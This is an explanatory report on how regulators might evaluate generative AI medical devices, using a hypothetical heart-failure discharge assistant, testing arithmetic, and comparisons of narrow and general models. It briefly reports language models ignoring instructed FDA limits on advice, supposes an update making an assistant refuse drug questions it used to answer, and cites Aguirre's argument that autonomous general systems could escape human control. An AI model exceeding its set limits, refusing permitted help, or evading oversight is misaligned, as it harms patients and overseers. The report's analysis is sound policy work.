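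| What they test | Possible criterion | Where the difficulty lies |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations | Every weight conversion and weekly weight gain is correct | Little difficulty, since each has one right answer |
| Emergencies | With 95% confidence, the assistant misses fewer than 2% of scripted emergencies | Doctors must agree on which cases are emergencies |
| Needless alarms | At most 10% of other conversations end in urgent advice | A stricter limit may cause more missed emergencies |
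| Scope | The assistant refuses every request to change a dose, but at most 2% of permitted questions | Many questions fall on the border |
| Communication | Clinicians rate 95% of answers as clear and not falsely reassuring | Clinicians may disagree with each other |
| Consistency | The advice is equally urgent in 99% of repeats and rewordings | Nobody can list every possible wording |

Because emergencies are rare, the assistant could stay within the limit on needless alarms and still be wrong in most of its urgent warnings. If 20 of every 1,000 conversations involve an emergency, it could correctly send almost all 20 patients to urgent care and send another 98 needlessly, so only about one urgent warning in six would be right.

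The scope criterion is harder to write. Suppose a patient who has been vomiting all day asks whether to take the evening water tablet, which removes fluid from the body. If the system repeats the discharge letter, the patient could become dangerously dehydrated, but the system is not allowed to change the dose. If it refuses to answer, the patient has to guess. The best answer is probably to tell the patient to call the ward, but the engineers have to think of this case before they can write a criterion for it.

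Testing consistency takes many repeats when a model's answers vary randomly. Suppose the assistant gives a dangerous answer to a question one time in 200. A tester who asks the question ten times has only a 5% chance of seeing that answer. The tester would need to ask it 598 times for a 95% chance, by the same formula used for the altitude adviser.

That covers one wording of one question. Testing 300 situations in 20 wordings each, with only 10 repeats per wording, would produce 60,000 answers to grade. A clinician who spent a minute on each would need 1,000 hours.

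A second language model could do most of the grading. According to Innolitics, the FDA would expect such a grader, like a human expert, to be independent of both the company and the developer of the underlying model. Suppose 300 of the 60,000 answers are unsafe, and the grader catches 90% of them but also flags 2% of the safe ones. It flags 270 unsafe answers and 1,194 safe ones, and clinicians can check all 1,464 in about 24 hours. It also passes 30 unsafe answers, which will go unnoticed unless clinicians check a sample of the answers it approved.

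Clinical confirmation requires choosing what to compare the assistant with. According to Wilson Sonsini, the options include a panel of clinicians, typical clinicians in practice, and the care patients would get without the device. In a shadow deployment, a panel might agree with the assistant's advice in 91 of 100 cases and with an ordinary nurse's in 88. The assistant would match the nurse but fail a requirement of 95% agreement with the panel. When no nurse is available, such as at two in the morning, the fairest comparison might be with no advice.

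*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) argues that the FDA has skipped the earlier step of explaining how to write design inputs for a device with varied outputs. Design inputs are the written requirements for a product, and device makers normally derive acceptance criteria from them. A requirement such as "give safe advice" cannot be tested. Lenz also considers benchmarking and clinical confirmation to be essentially verification and validation under new names.

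This objection is convincing. The assistant's calculations are easy to test because the engineers can state the requirement exactly. A larger benchmark won't help with the vomiting patient until someone decides what the assistant should do.

### Physicians, industry and patients

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that health care provider groups want the makers of these devices held responsible for safety and performance, on the grounds that makers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. The AMA, which represents US physicians, called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting innovation.

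However, a developer can't control the information a hospital gives the discharge assistant. If a letter is outdated, the assistant may accurately copy the wrong dose from it. Hospitals would therefore have to remain responsible for the information they supply.

Business groups are more worried about unclear rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but asks for objective criteria and worked examples, because without them two companies might place similar devices differently. The Chamber also opposes treating a function as riskier just because patients use it. It wants devices tested on specific tasks rather than for "competency", a word that could imply a general ability the device doesn't have. Task-specific tests would suit the discharge assistant, since a good score for medical knowledge wouldn't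 show that it recognizes worsening heart failure.

Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wanted more scrutiny of chatbots and AI companions, whether or not companies market them for health. The FDA's grid would not cover most of these products because it applies only to medical devices. Healthcare Dive reported that in the agency's earlier consultation on monitoring AI devices, patients wanted stronger reporting after release, while device companies preferred the existing rules.

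Some lawyers also question whether the FDA has authority over devices that can do a doctor's job, as Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports. US states license doctors, so an exam modeled on medical training brings the FDA close to the states' role.

### Less evidence before release, more monitoring afterward

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for stronger monitoring afterward. Companies might repeat the benchmarks regularly, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for drift. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices authorized, strongly favors this trade. It argues that a study before release tests only one version at one moment, and that its cost can bankrupt a company before it earns anything.

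Monitoring can find problems that no study would have predicted, but random samples contain few examples of rare, dangerous errors, just as they contain few missed cases of a rare disease. If clinicians review 500 of the discharge assistant's conversations each month, about 10 will involve an emergency. At a miss rate of 1%, they will find one missed emergency every ten months on average, so they could take years to notice that the rate had doubled.

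Lenz notes that the FDA has offered a similar trade in older guidance but has been reluctant to use it. The agency would also need a way to evaluate companies' monitoring plans, and it cited the lack of one as a reason against Harrison.ai's petition.

### Has the FDA authorized a generative device?

In September 2026 a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorized a generative AI device. But McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) reports that in June the company UpDoc announced FDA clearance for what it describes as the first medical software with patient-facing large language models.

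UpDoc, which helps adults with type 2 diabetes follow an insulin plan set by their health care provider, may or may not count as a generative device, depending on the definition. Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* explains that the language model handles the conversation, while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes a "Conversation Service" but does not mention a language model. The FDA cleared UpDoc as substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an existing insulin management system.

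The FDA's summary lists clinical studies as "not applicable". UpDoc instead submitted software tests and studies of whether patients and providers could use the product safely. This evidence is reasonable for a calculator that follows a provider's instructions but would be far too little for a model that chose the doses itself.

The conversation can still affect the dose. Suppose a doctor's plan raises the insulin dose when the average of three morning glucose readings exceeds 130. A patient reports readings of 124, 126 and 115, which average 122. If the software transcribes "one fifteen" as 150, the average becomes 133, and the algorithm follows the plan correctly but raises the dose because of the wrong reading. Asking the patient to confirm each reading on the screen would catch most such errors. The public summary gives no error rate for spoken readings.

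Other generative products are at earlier stages. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA has given breakthrough designation to tools that draft radiology reports and analyze pathology images. This designation gives a company closer contact with the agency and faster review, but does not allow it to sell the product.

### Reaching patients before authorization

Some generative devices can reach patients sooner through a pilot program. Under the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, a manufacturer can ask the agency not to enforce certain requirements, including authorization before marketing. The device must be for use in a Medicare payment program for chronic conditions such as diabetes, high blood pressure, chronic pain, depression and anxiety. The FDA expects to choose up to about ten US manufacturers in each of four clinical areas.

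The pilot excludes devices that could pose a serious risk to patients, and clinicians must supervise the treatment. The FDA may ask applicants for safety data, performance goals and a plan for monitoring and reporting. It expects participants to use the data they collect to apply for authorization later. However, manufacturers can also ask the agency not to enforce the rules on informed consent and ethics review, which normally protect people in medical research.

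One participant is Limbic, whose AI voice agent provides cognitive behavioral therapy by phone, according to MedTech Dive. The pilot could show how such an agent performs with ordinary patients, which benchmarks can't. But many people with depression improve anyway, so Limbic would need a suitable comparison group to show that its agent helped. The supervising clinician also has to find out quickly if a caller mentions suicide, because a therapy that seems low-risk for most callers could be dangerous for that one.

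### Banking and aviation

US bank regulators excluded generative and agentic AI from SR 26-2, their 2026 guidance on models. Banks can still use language models, though the exclusion does not amount to approval. They can voluntarily apply the guidance's principles to these models, and the laws on lending and on unsafe banking practices still apply.

The exclusion depends on the technology rather than the task, which can produce odd results. Suppose a bank uses a language model to read applicants' payslips and enter their monthly income into its credit model. SR 26-2 covers the credit model but not the payslip reader, although the reader's task is narrow and easy to test. The bank could have employees read 1,000 of the same payslips and count how often their figures differ from the language model's. A sensible validator would do this even without the guidance, because errors in income would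 make the credit model's predictions less accurate. The FDA's approach is more consistent here, since it judges a medical function by what the function does and what happens if it fails.

In aviation, EASA's non-binding draft concept paper of June 2026 extends to reinforcement learning, which developers also use to train language models. The planned joint standard ED-324/ARP6983 would not fit most current language models, because its first version covers only supervised learning.

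Learning assurance is a more basic problem, because it requires evidence about the training data. A supplier that licenses a language model usually can't inspect that data, and most of it has nothing to do with flying.

An airline can introduce a language model more easily in its offices than in the cockpit. The model could draft maintenance reports, for example, and might need no formal qualification if an engineer fully and independently verified each draft. But the airline would save less time, because the engineer would have to check every entry against the aircraft's records.

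### Rules for the underlying models

Other rules and tests apply to general-purpose models themselves, whatever products companies build on them. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of these models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the models, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Some open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements.

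The Act adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk". Any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is presumed to be in this category. Providers must evaluate these models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission can investigate and fine providers, but they do not need its permission to release a model.

Leading developers also have safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Each describes how the company tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and what safeguards it plans to use. The company writes the framework and can change it. Outside evaluators, such as the research nonprofit METR and the UK government's AI Security Institute, test some models too but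 don't license them.

None of this amounts to approval for a task. A model could meet every duty in the AI Act, stay below every danger threshold in its developer's framework and still wrongly tell a heart failure patient that gaining three kilograms in a week is normal. Nor would excellent evidence that the discharge assistant gives good advice show a regulator whether the underlying model can help someone attack a computer network.

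Information about the underlying model can still help a product reviewer. The FDA is considering voluntary master files, in which a model's developer would give the agency confidential details about the model. These could include the sources of the training data, known failures, test results for different groups of patients and commitments to announce updates. With the developer's permission, device companies could refer to the file without seeing its contents. The file would not authorize the model for any medical use.

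Developers may have little reason to submit a master file, because they can sell their models without one. The AI Act requires them to give information directly to the companies that build on their models. The two approaches would work well together, because a device company needs to know a model's limits while it designs the product, and a regulator may need details that the developer won't share with customers.

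### When the model under a narrow product changes

A company that wants approval for a product built on a general-purpose model can narrow the product by stating one intended use, restricting its inputs and outputs, and leaving the most dangerous calculations to conventional software, as UpDoc does with insulin doses. The regulator then has a definite task to review. Patients get a more flexible way to use the product, and the company doesn't have to prove that the language model is safe for everything else it can do.

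This compromise is weakest when the underlying model changes. The model's developer may update it to improve its coding or to make it refuse more questions about drugs. After the second kind of update, the discharge assistant might stop explaining what the water tablets are for, even though the company that sells it has changed nothing. The update might also make the assistant better at most questions but slightly worse at recognizing emergencies.

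Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering a range of controls for changes to generative devices. A company might only have to document some changes in its own quality system, but might need the FDA's authorization before making others. A predetermined change control plan could cover certain updates, but Hall Render notes that companies may find it difficult to specify them in advance. UpDoc's authorized plan lists changes such as new languages, insulin products and data sources, but not a new language model.

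The company can use a fixed version of the model under a contract that requires notice of any changes. It can also rerun its benchmarks every night, as Innolitics has proposed, to catch unannounced changes. But a small nightly test may not reveal a change immediately. Suppose the assistant misses 1% of emergencies and an update raises this to 2%. In a nightly test of 300 scripted emergencies, the expected number of misses rises from three to six. If the company investigates whenever there are seven or more misses, it will have about one false alarm a month and only a 39% chance of detecting the change on the first night. Over ten nights, the test would produce about 60 misses instead of about 30, which would be hard to overlook, but patients would have been using the worse version for ten days.

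A fixed version avoids this problem only while the developer keeps it available. When the developer retires it, the company has to move to a new model, host the old one itself if the license allows, or withdraw the product. It may then have to repeat its benchmarks, its clinical confirmation and perhaps its FDA submission on a schedule set by a supplier that the FDA doesn't regulate.

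## Why a narrow scope makes approval easier, and where it does not

The FDA has authorized more than 1,600 AI devices for stated uses but is still asking how to evaluate generative ones. People often explain the difference by saying that a narrow system gives reviewers less to check. That explanation combines six premises:

1. The developer makes a finite claim that testers can check.
2. A reference standard exists for the task.
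3. Testers can set bounds on the inputs and sample from within them.
4. An error does limited harm, and a fallback exists.
5. The version in use is the version that testers examined.
6. One party answers for the product.

The altitude adviser from Collins Aerospace fits all six premises. An older algorithm supplies the right answers, and the pilot can ignore bad advice. Few other systems fit the premises as well, and some of the premises have little to do with how narrow the task is.

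### Which premises depend on a narrow task

A narrow scope makes approval easier because it gives the reviewer a finite claim to check. A reviewer can test whether IDx-DR detects one disease in adults with diabetes, but nobody can list everything a language model might do. A company can make a narrow claim for a product built on a language model, but it must then show that the product stays within that claim. In *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) told two popular language models to follow the FDA's limits for unregulated decision support. Both readily gave the kind of advice that would make them medical devices. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* describes a similar problem under EU device law, which requires a manufacturer to define and estimate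 its product's risks. A language model's general abilities make that difficult, even after a company has adapted the model to one medical task.

Whether a reference standard exists depends on the task. When a language model converts pounds to kilograms, its answer can be checked against an exact standard. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* points out that doctors have no gold standard for supporting a sepsis patient's circulation, so there is no reference standard for a narrow program that recommends this treatment.

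Narrow products often accept a limited range of inputs because their makers exclude some patients. DERM, for example, can't assess about a quarter of the lesions on the NHS's urgent pathway. A general-purpose model accepts many more kinds of input, and each may need its own experts. According to *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, a model that combines skin photographs, pathology slides and patient records needs dermatologists, pathologists and perhaps other specialists to check it, and they have to agree on how to grade it. Its training data may also be so large that testers can't easily tell whether it contains the test cases.

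A narrow task does not limit the harm from an error. Collision avoidance is a narrow task, but a wrong instruction could destroy two aircraft. The usual fallback is a person, whose judgment may not be independent of the software. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* cites experiments in which AI advice significantly changed doctors' treatment decisions. In other experiments, explanations of the AI's output did not help doctors identify biased models.

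Developers can freeze a model of any size, but companies often update general-purpose platforms. *Can Vision-Enabled Large Language Models Interpret Selected Static Urologic Images?* tested four of these platforms on 16 images in May 2025, and Gemini declined to interpret any of them. The paper calls its results a snapshot. Narrow models change too, as when hospitals tune Epic's sepsis model. *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* proposes that trials treat the model, its users and its updates as one changing system. A regulator that accepted this would be approving a way of managing change, much as the FDA does with predetermined change control plans.

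Responsibility depends mostly on contracts and supply chains. Digital Diagnostics accepts liability for IDx-DR's diagnoses, while a bank and its vendor may each understand only part of how a credit score works. Responsibility also depends on how the system is used. In the United States, a health care provider who harms a patient by using a device in a way the FDA has not approved can be legally responsible, according to *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*.

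### The arithmetic of breadth

Suppose a company wants to show with 95% confidence that its system is wrong in fewer than 1% of cases on one task. By the exact formula behind the rule of three, it needs to test at least 299 cases without an error. If the system makes one error, the company needs 473 cases. A system with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would get through 299 cases without an error only 22% of the time, so a sensible company would plan a larger test.

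Now suppose the company offers a general-purpose model for 87 medical tasks. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* describes a test with that many tasks, BRIDGE, which evaluated 95 language models on real clinical data. The model's accuracy may differ between eight patient groups (two sexes in four age bands) and between three kinds of user (patients, nurses and doctors). The company then has 87 × 8 × 3 = 2,088 claims to support.

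With that many tests, some bad results will look good by luck. If the true error rate were exactly 1% everywhere, about 100 of the 2,088 claims would still pass. The Bonferroni correction, a standard remedy, divides the permitted 5% chance of a mistake by the number of claims, m, so the number of cases per claim, n, becomes:

n = ln(0.05 ÷ m) ÷ ln(0.99)

| Scope | Claims | Total cases, uncorrected | Cases per claim, corrected | Total cases, corrected |
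|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One task | 1 | 299 | 299 | 299 |
| One task, 8 patient groups | 8 | 2,392 | 505 | 4,040 |
| 87 tasks | 87 | 26,013 | 743 | 64,641 |
| 87 tasks, 8 patient groups | 696 | 208,104 | 950 | 661,200 |
| 87 tasks, 8 patient groups, 3 kinds of user | 2,088 | 624,312 | 1,059 | 2,211,192 |

Most of the increase comes from having more claims to test. The correction raises the number of cases per claim by a factor of only 3.5, because that number grows with the logarithm of the number of claims. At a minute per answer, one clinician would need about 18 years of full-time work to grade all 2.2 million.

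The company needs the correction if it can keep the claims that pass and drop the rest. If the regulator requires all 2,088 claims to pass, the correction is unnecessary, because a product with even one bad combination already has less than a 5% chance of approval. But even a product that makes only one error per million cases would then have just a 54% chance of getting through all 624,312 cases without a mistake, so the company would have to run a larger test that allowed some errors.

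Regulators don't demand this much evidence even for narrow systems. The IDx-DR trial ruled out a sensitivity of 75%, which is a much weaker result than showing an error rate below 1%, and the main DERM studies included almost nobody with black skin. The calculation compares how much testing it takes to support narrow and broad claims equally well, but it doesn't predict what a regulator would ask for.

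### Can results on one task count as evidence for another?

The calculation assumes that a model's results on one task don't help predict its results on any other, which is too pessimistic. A model that summarizes discharge letters accurately will probably do well on referral letters. If tasks share structure, a company could test some of them thoroughly and use the results to predict the rest.

Sun, Gibbons and colleagues (2025) warn in *Beyond Benchmarks* that nobody has shown that benchmark results carry over to the practically infinite range of tasks a generalist medical AI could do. GPT-4 reached a passing score on Japan's medical licensing exams, for example, but language models sometimes chose answers that a doctor must never choose. Sun and colleagues propose measuring the abilities behind the scores, as psychologists do with people. They cite an analysis in which three factors (reasoning,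 comprehension and core language modeling) explained 82% of the variance in language models' results on 27 tasks.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) provides more direct evidence. Using 15 language models and 63 tasks, it describes what each question demands and what each model can do, then uses these profiles to predict whether a model will answer a particular question correctly. Its predictions were better than those of the other methods tested, especially on new tasks and benchmarks.

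This is good evidence that tasks share structure, but a regulator may need more precision. Suppose models' scores on a typical task have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If three factors explain 82% of the variance, the part they leave unexplained has a standard deviation of:

10 × √(1 − 0.82) ≈ 4.2 percentage points

A prediction that accurate is enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but not a 1% error rate from a 4% one.

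A model can also perform differently on similar tasks. *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (2026) reports scores for two models on images of abdominal organs. GPT-6 Luna Decisions scored 0.82 on three-dimensional images, 0.71 on views from the front and 0.68 on views from the side, while Jev 1.14 scored 0.84, 0.82 and 0.80. A tester who saw only the scores for three-dimensional images would have thought the two models almost equally good at all three tasks.

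A broader system's outputs must also agree with each other, a requirement that a single-task product doesn't have. *Volumetric Radiology AI in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a risk estimate that contradicts the amount of disease the same system describes. Each output could be right often enough to pass its own test and still conflict with the other in a particular patient.

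Predictions from shared structure are probably most useful for deciding where to test. The company could run large tests on tasks where the prediction is uncertain or an error could kill someone, and smaller tests elsewhere. Sun and colleagues suggest dividing human oversight in a similar way, with clinicians reviewing only cases where neither success nor failure is clearly predictable. Someone would first have to check the predictions against clinical practice, and the data for that are scarce. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* reports that only 5% of 519 studies of language models in health care used real patient data.

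### Did officials write the rules for narrow products?

Narrow systems may have an advantage simply because the rules suit them. Weissman and colleagues note that US regulators work within a decades-old framework meant for traditional devices. A process that starts with one intended use favors a product that has only one. Doctors, who are generalists, go through a different kind of approval, and the FDA's competency-based proposal borrows from it.

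Better rules of that kind could remove part of the difficulty. But the FAA managed to agree on evidence for the altitude adviser even though aviation's software standard suits neural networks badly, including narrow ones. It helped that the task was easy to define and the risk level was low. The figure of 299 cases doesn't come from any regulation, and while new rules can change how much uncertainty a regulator accepts, they can't make a small sample more informative. Exams work for doctors partly because long experience has shown which skills go together in people. Researchers have only begun to collect similar evidence for language models.

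### When people use a narrow tool for something else

An approval covers the intended use, and users may not keep to it. The FDA's *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), a letter to health care providers, concerns software that looks for a common cause of stroke, blockages in the brain's large arteries. The software moves suspicious scans up the queue but does not diagnose patients, and a doctor is supposed to read every scan, including those it doesn't flag. The FDA wrote that information from real-world use suggested providers might not know this. It warned that misuse could lead to misdiagnosis, injury or death, and that some products do not cover every artery.

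Suppose the software finds 90 of 100 blockages. In the intended workflow, the other ten patients wait longer for a doctor to read their scans. If doctors treat an unflagged scan as normal, those ten patients may not get treatment in time. The software's accuracy is the same in both cases, so the evidence behind the clearance would not show the problem.

Manufacturers contribute to such mistakes. *How AI should be used in radiology*, an analysis of commercial products, found that many had incomplete or ambiguous statements of intended use.

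A written scope at least makes misuse recognizable. The FDA could tell hospitals what they were doing wrong because it had a statement of what the software was for. A chatbot that answers any medical question has no comparable limit. But a written limit protects patients only if users know about it, so technical limits are better where they are possible. IDx-DR, for example, gives no diagnosis when an image is poor, even if the clinic has never read the label.

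### A narrow task in an open environment

A self-driving car has one task, but it has to cope with whatever happens on the road. Suppose engineers describe driving conditions with ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether it is dark, raining or there are roadworks. These questions leave out most of what makes driving difficult, but they still make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. At 299 cases per combination, the engineers need 306,176 cases before any correction, nearly 12 times as many as for the 87 medical tasks without subgroups.

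The company can respond by restricting the operational design domain, for example to dry roads in one city during the day. If that fixes the answers to five of the ten questions, 32 combinations remain and the engineers need 9,568 cases, though the car must still detect when it is leaving that domain. The objection is largely correct, because the number of tasks is a poor measure of how much testers have to cover. A narrow task reduces the evidence a company needs only when the environment is also limited.

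### Approved tools that interfere with each other

Reviewers usually assess one product at a time, while a hospital may run dozens. Twenty tools form 190 pairs, and one tool in a pair can change the data the other relies on. If a model correctly warns that a patient may die and doctors save the patient, the records show a very ill patient who survived. A model that later trains on those records may learn that such patients are at low risk.

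Vaid and colleagues simulated this with data from 130,000 intensive care admissions, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). A model that predicted deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining. When a hospital built that model while already using one for kidney injury, the new model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. When a hospital started using both models at the same time, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

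Tools can also compete for the same staff and equipment. *Sequencing AI Automation and Data Interoperability in Oncology Using a Scenario-Planning Framework* describes a simulated cancer service. In the simulation, adding AI tools without connecting the data systems raised the average wait from 29.4 to 37.1 days. The triage tools caught more possible cancers but raised more false alarms, which used up biopsy and laboratory capacity. When the simulation included both AI tools and connected systems, the wait fell to 14.9 days.

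Both studies are simulations, so the size of these effects in real hospitals is uncertain. Hospitals can reduce the risk by recording when a prediction influenced treatment and by simulating updates before installing them, as Vaid and colleagues recommend. US regulators already advise banks to consider aggregate risk across their models. A single general-purpose model wouldn't avoid the problem, because its advice would also change the records. A fault in that model could also affect every task at once.

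A hospital with many narrow tools also has to choose the right one for each patient. *Picking the Right Specialist* (2026) tested this with diagnostic tools on VinDr, a set of medical images. Choosing a tool at random gave an F1 score of 20.8%, always using the best single tool gave 24.8%, and a perfect choice for every case would have given 66.2%. The researchers' program chose better than the alternatives they tested. But a program that directs any patient to any tool itself has a broad task, and approvals of the individual tools don't cover it.

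### The policy argument for narrow AI

Some people want governments to steer AI development as a whole toward narrow tools. In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that the most acute dangers come from systems that combine high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence. Aguirre argues that such systems could escape human control, and that systems lacking at least one of these properties are easier to manage.

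Aguirre proposes strict liability for companies that build systems with all three properties, who would have to pay for harm even if they had not been careless. Every company responsible for the product would be liable, and together they would have to divide the cost. A developer could avoid strict liability with a safety case, a reasoned argument backed by evidence, showing, for example, that its system is narrow, weak or passive. Licensing would follow, with requirements ranging from simple notification to numerical safety guarantees before development begins. Limits on computing power would be a backstop.

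Aguirre thinks people would lose surprisingly little by relying on narrow systems, since many of the most capable systems are already narrow. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4. Narrow tools could also work together in larger systems that people can monitor, but because choosing and combining tools is difficult, someone would probably also have to review the whole system.

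The breadth calculation supports one part of this proposal. Aguirre wants safety guarantees to include a probability of failure and a reason to believe it, and a developer can provide both far more easily for one task than for 2,088 claims. The approval of eye-screening software is much weaker evidence for Aguirre's main concern, losing control of very powerful AI.

A narrow system is not necessarily safe, as Aguirre acknowledges. Aguirre compares a tool to a chainsaw, which is dangerous but less inherently so than a pet tiger, and would put an expert virology system in a higher licensing tier even if it were narrow and passive. Proof that a system works well usually supports approval, but if the system could help someone design a virus, that proof would be a reason for more restrictions.

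### Do general models perform better?

A policy that favors narrow tools could also deprive people of better ones. In *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care* (Freudenberg, Knitza and colleagues, 2026), seven breast cancer specialists compared treatment plans without knowing which system had written them. They put ChatGPT-5 Thinking, a general-purpose model with no medical certification, first in 135 of 140 rankings. Its average safety rating was 4.4 out of 5, compared with 2.6 for Prof. Valmed, a certified Class IIb device in the EU. The study used only 20 fictitious patients and allowed no follow-up questions. ChatGPT's answers were also more than twice as long, which may have made them look more thorough.

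*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), a larger comparison, also found that general-purpose models did better than specialized assistants, including OpenEvidence. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes the dispute after a journal published the study. OpenEvidence called for a retraction, partly because the general models may have trained on the benchmark questions. A later part of the study avoids most of that problem because doctors judged answers to 100 real clinical questions without knowing which system wrote each answer. A different preprint found OpenEvidence better, but the company had helped collect the data and paid the doctors who rated the answers.

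Other comparisons are mixed. General-purpose models consistently beat medical ones in *LiveMedBench* (2026), which tested 38 language models. In *Medmarks* (2026), medical versions did better than the general models they were based on. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) reports that general-purpose models avoided invented findings in a median of 76.6% of cases, compared with 51.3% for medical models.

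Most of these specialized systems are language models that answer many kinds of medical question, so they are not as narrow as IDx-DR. *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* provides a closer test because it compared general-purpose models with a neural network built only to read recordings of the heart's electrical activity for signs of a heart attack caused by a blocked artery. The network found 23 of 24 such heart attacks but raised four false alarms among 12 other patients. ChatGPT 5.2 found 13 of the heart attacks and Gemini 3 Pro found 14. The sample was small, and newer general-purpose models may do better.

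*Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) suggests that the best choice between a specialist and a general model depends partly on the hospital. Specialist models may be preferable for immediate use on the type of image they were built for, but a hospital with labeled images and the means to test a model can often do as well or better by adapting a general one.

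Favoring narrow tools probably does little harm where the input is standard and the answer is clear, as with a heart recording. It could do much more harm for open questions, such as how to treat a patient's cancer. Certification shows that a tool met the requirements for its claim, but a certified tool that was easier to review can still give a patient a worse treatment plan.
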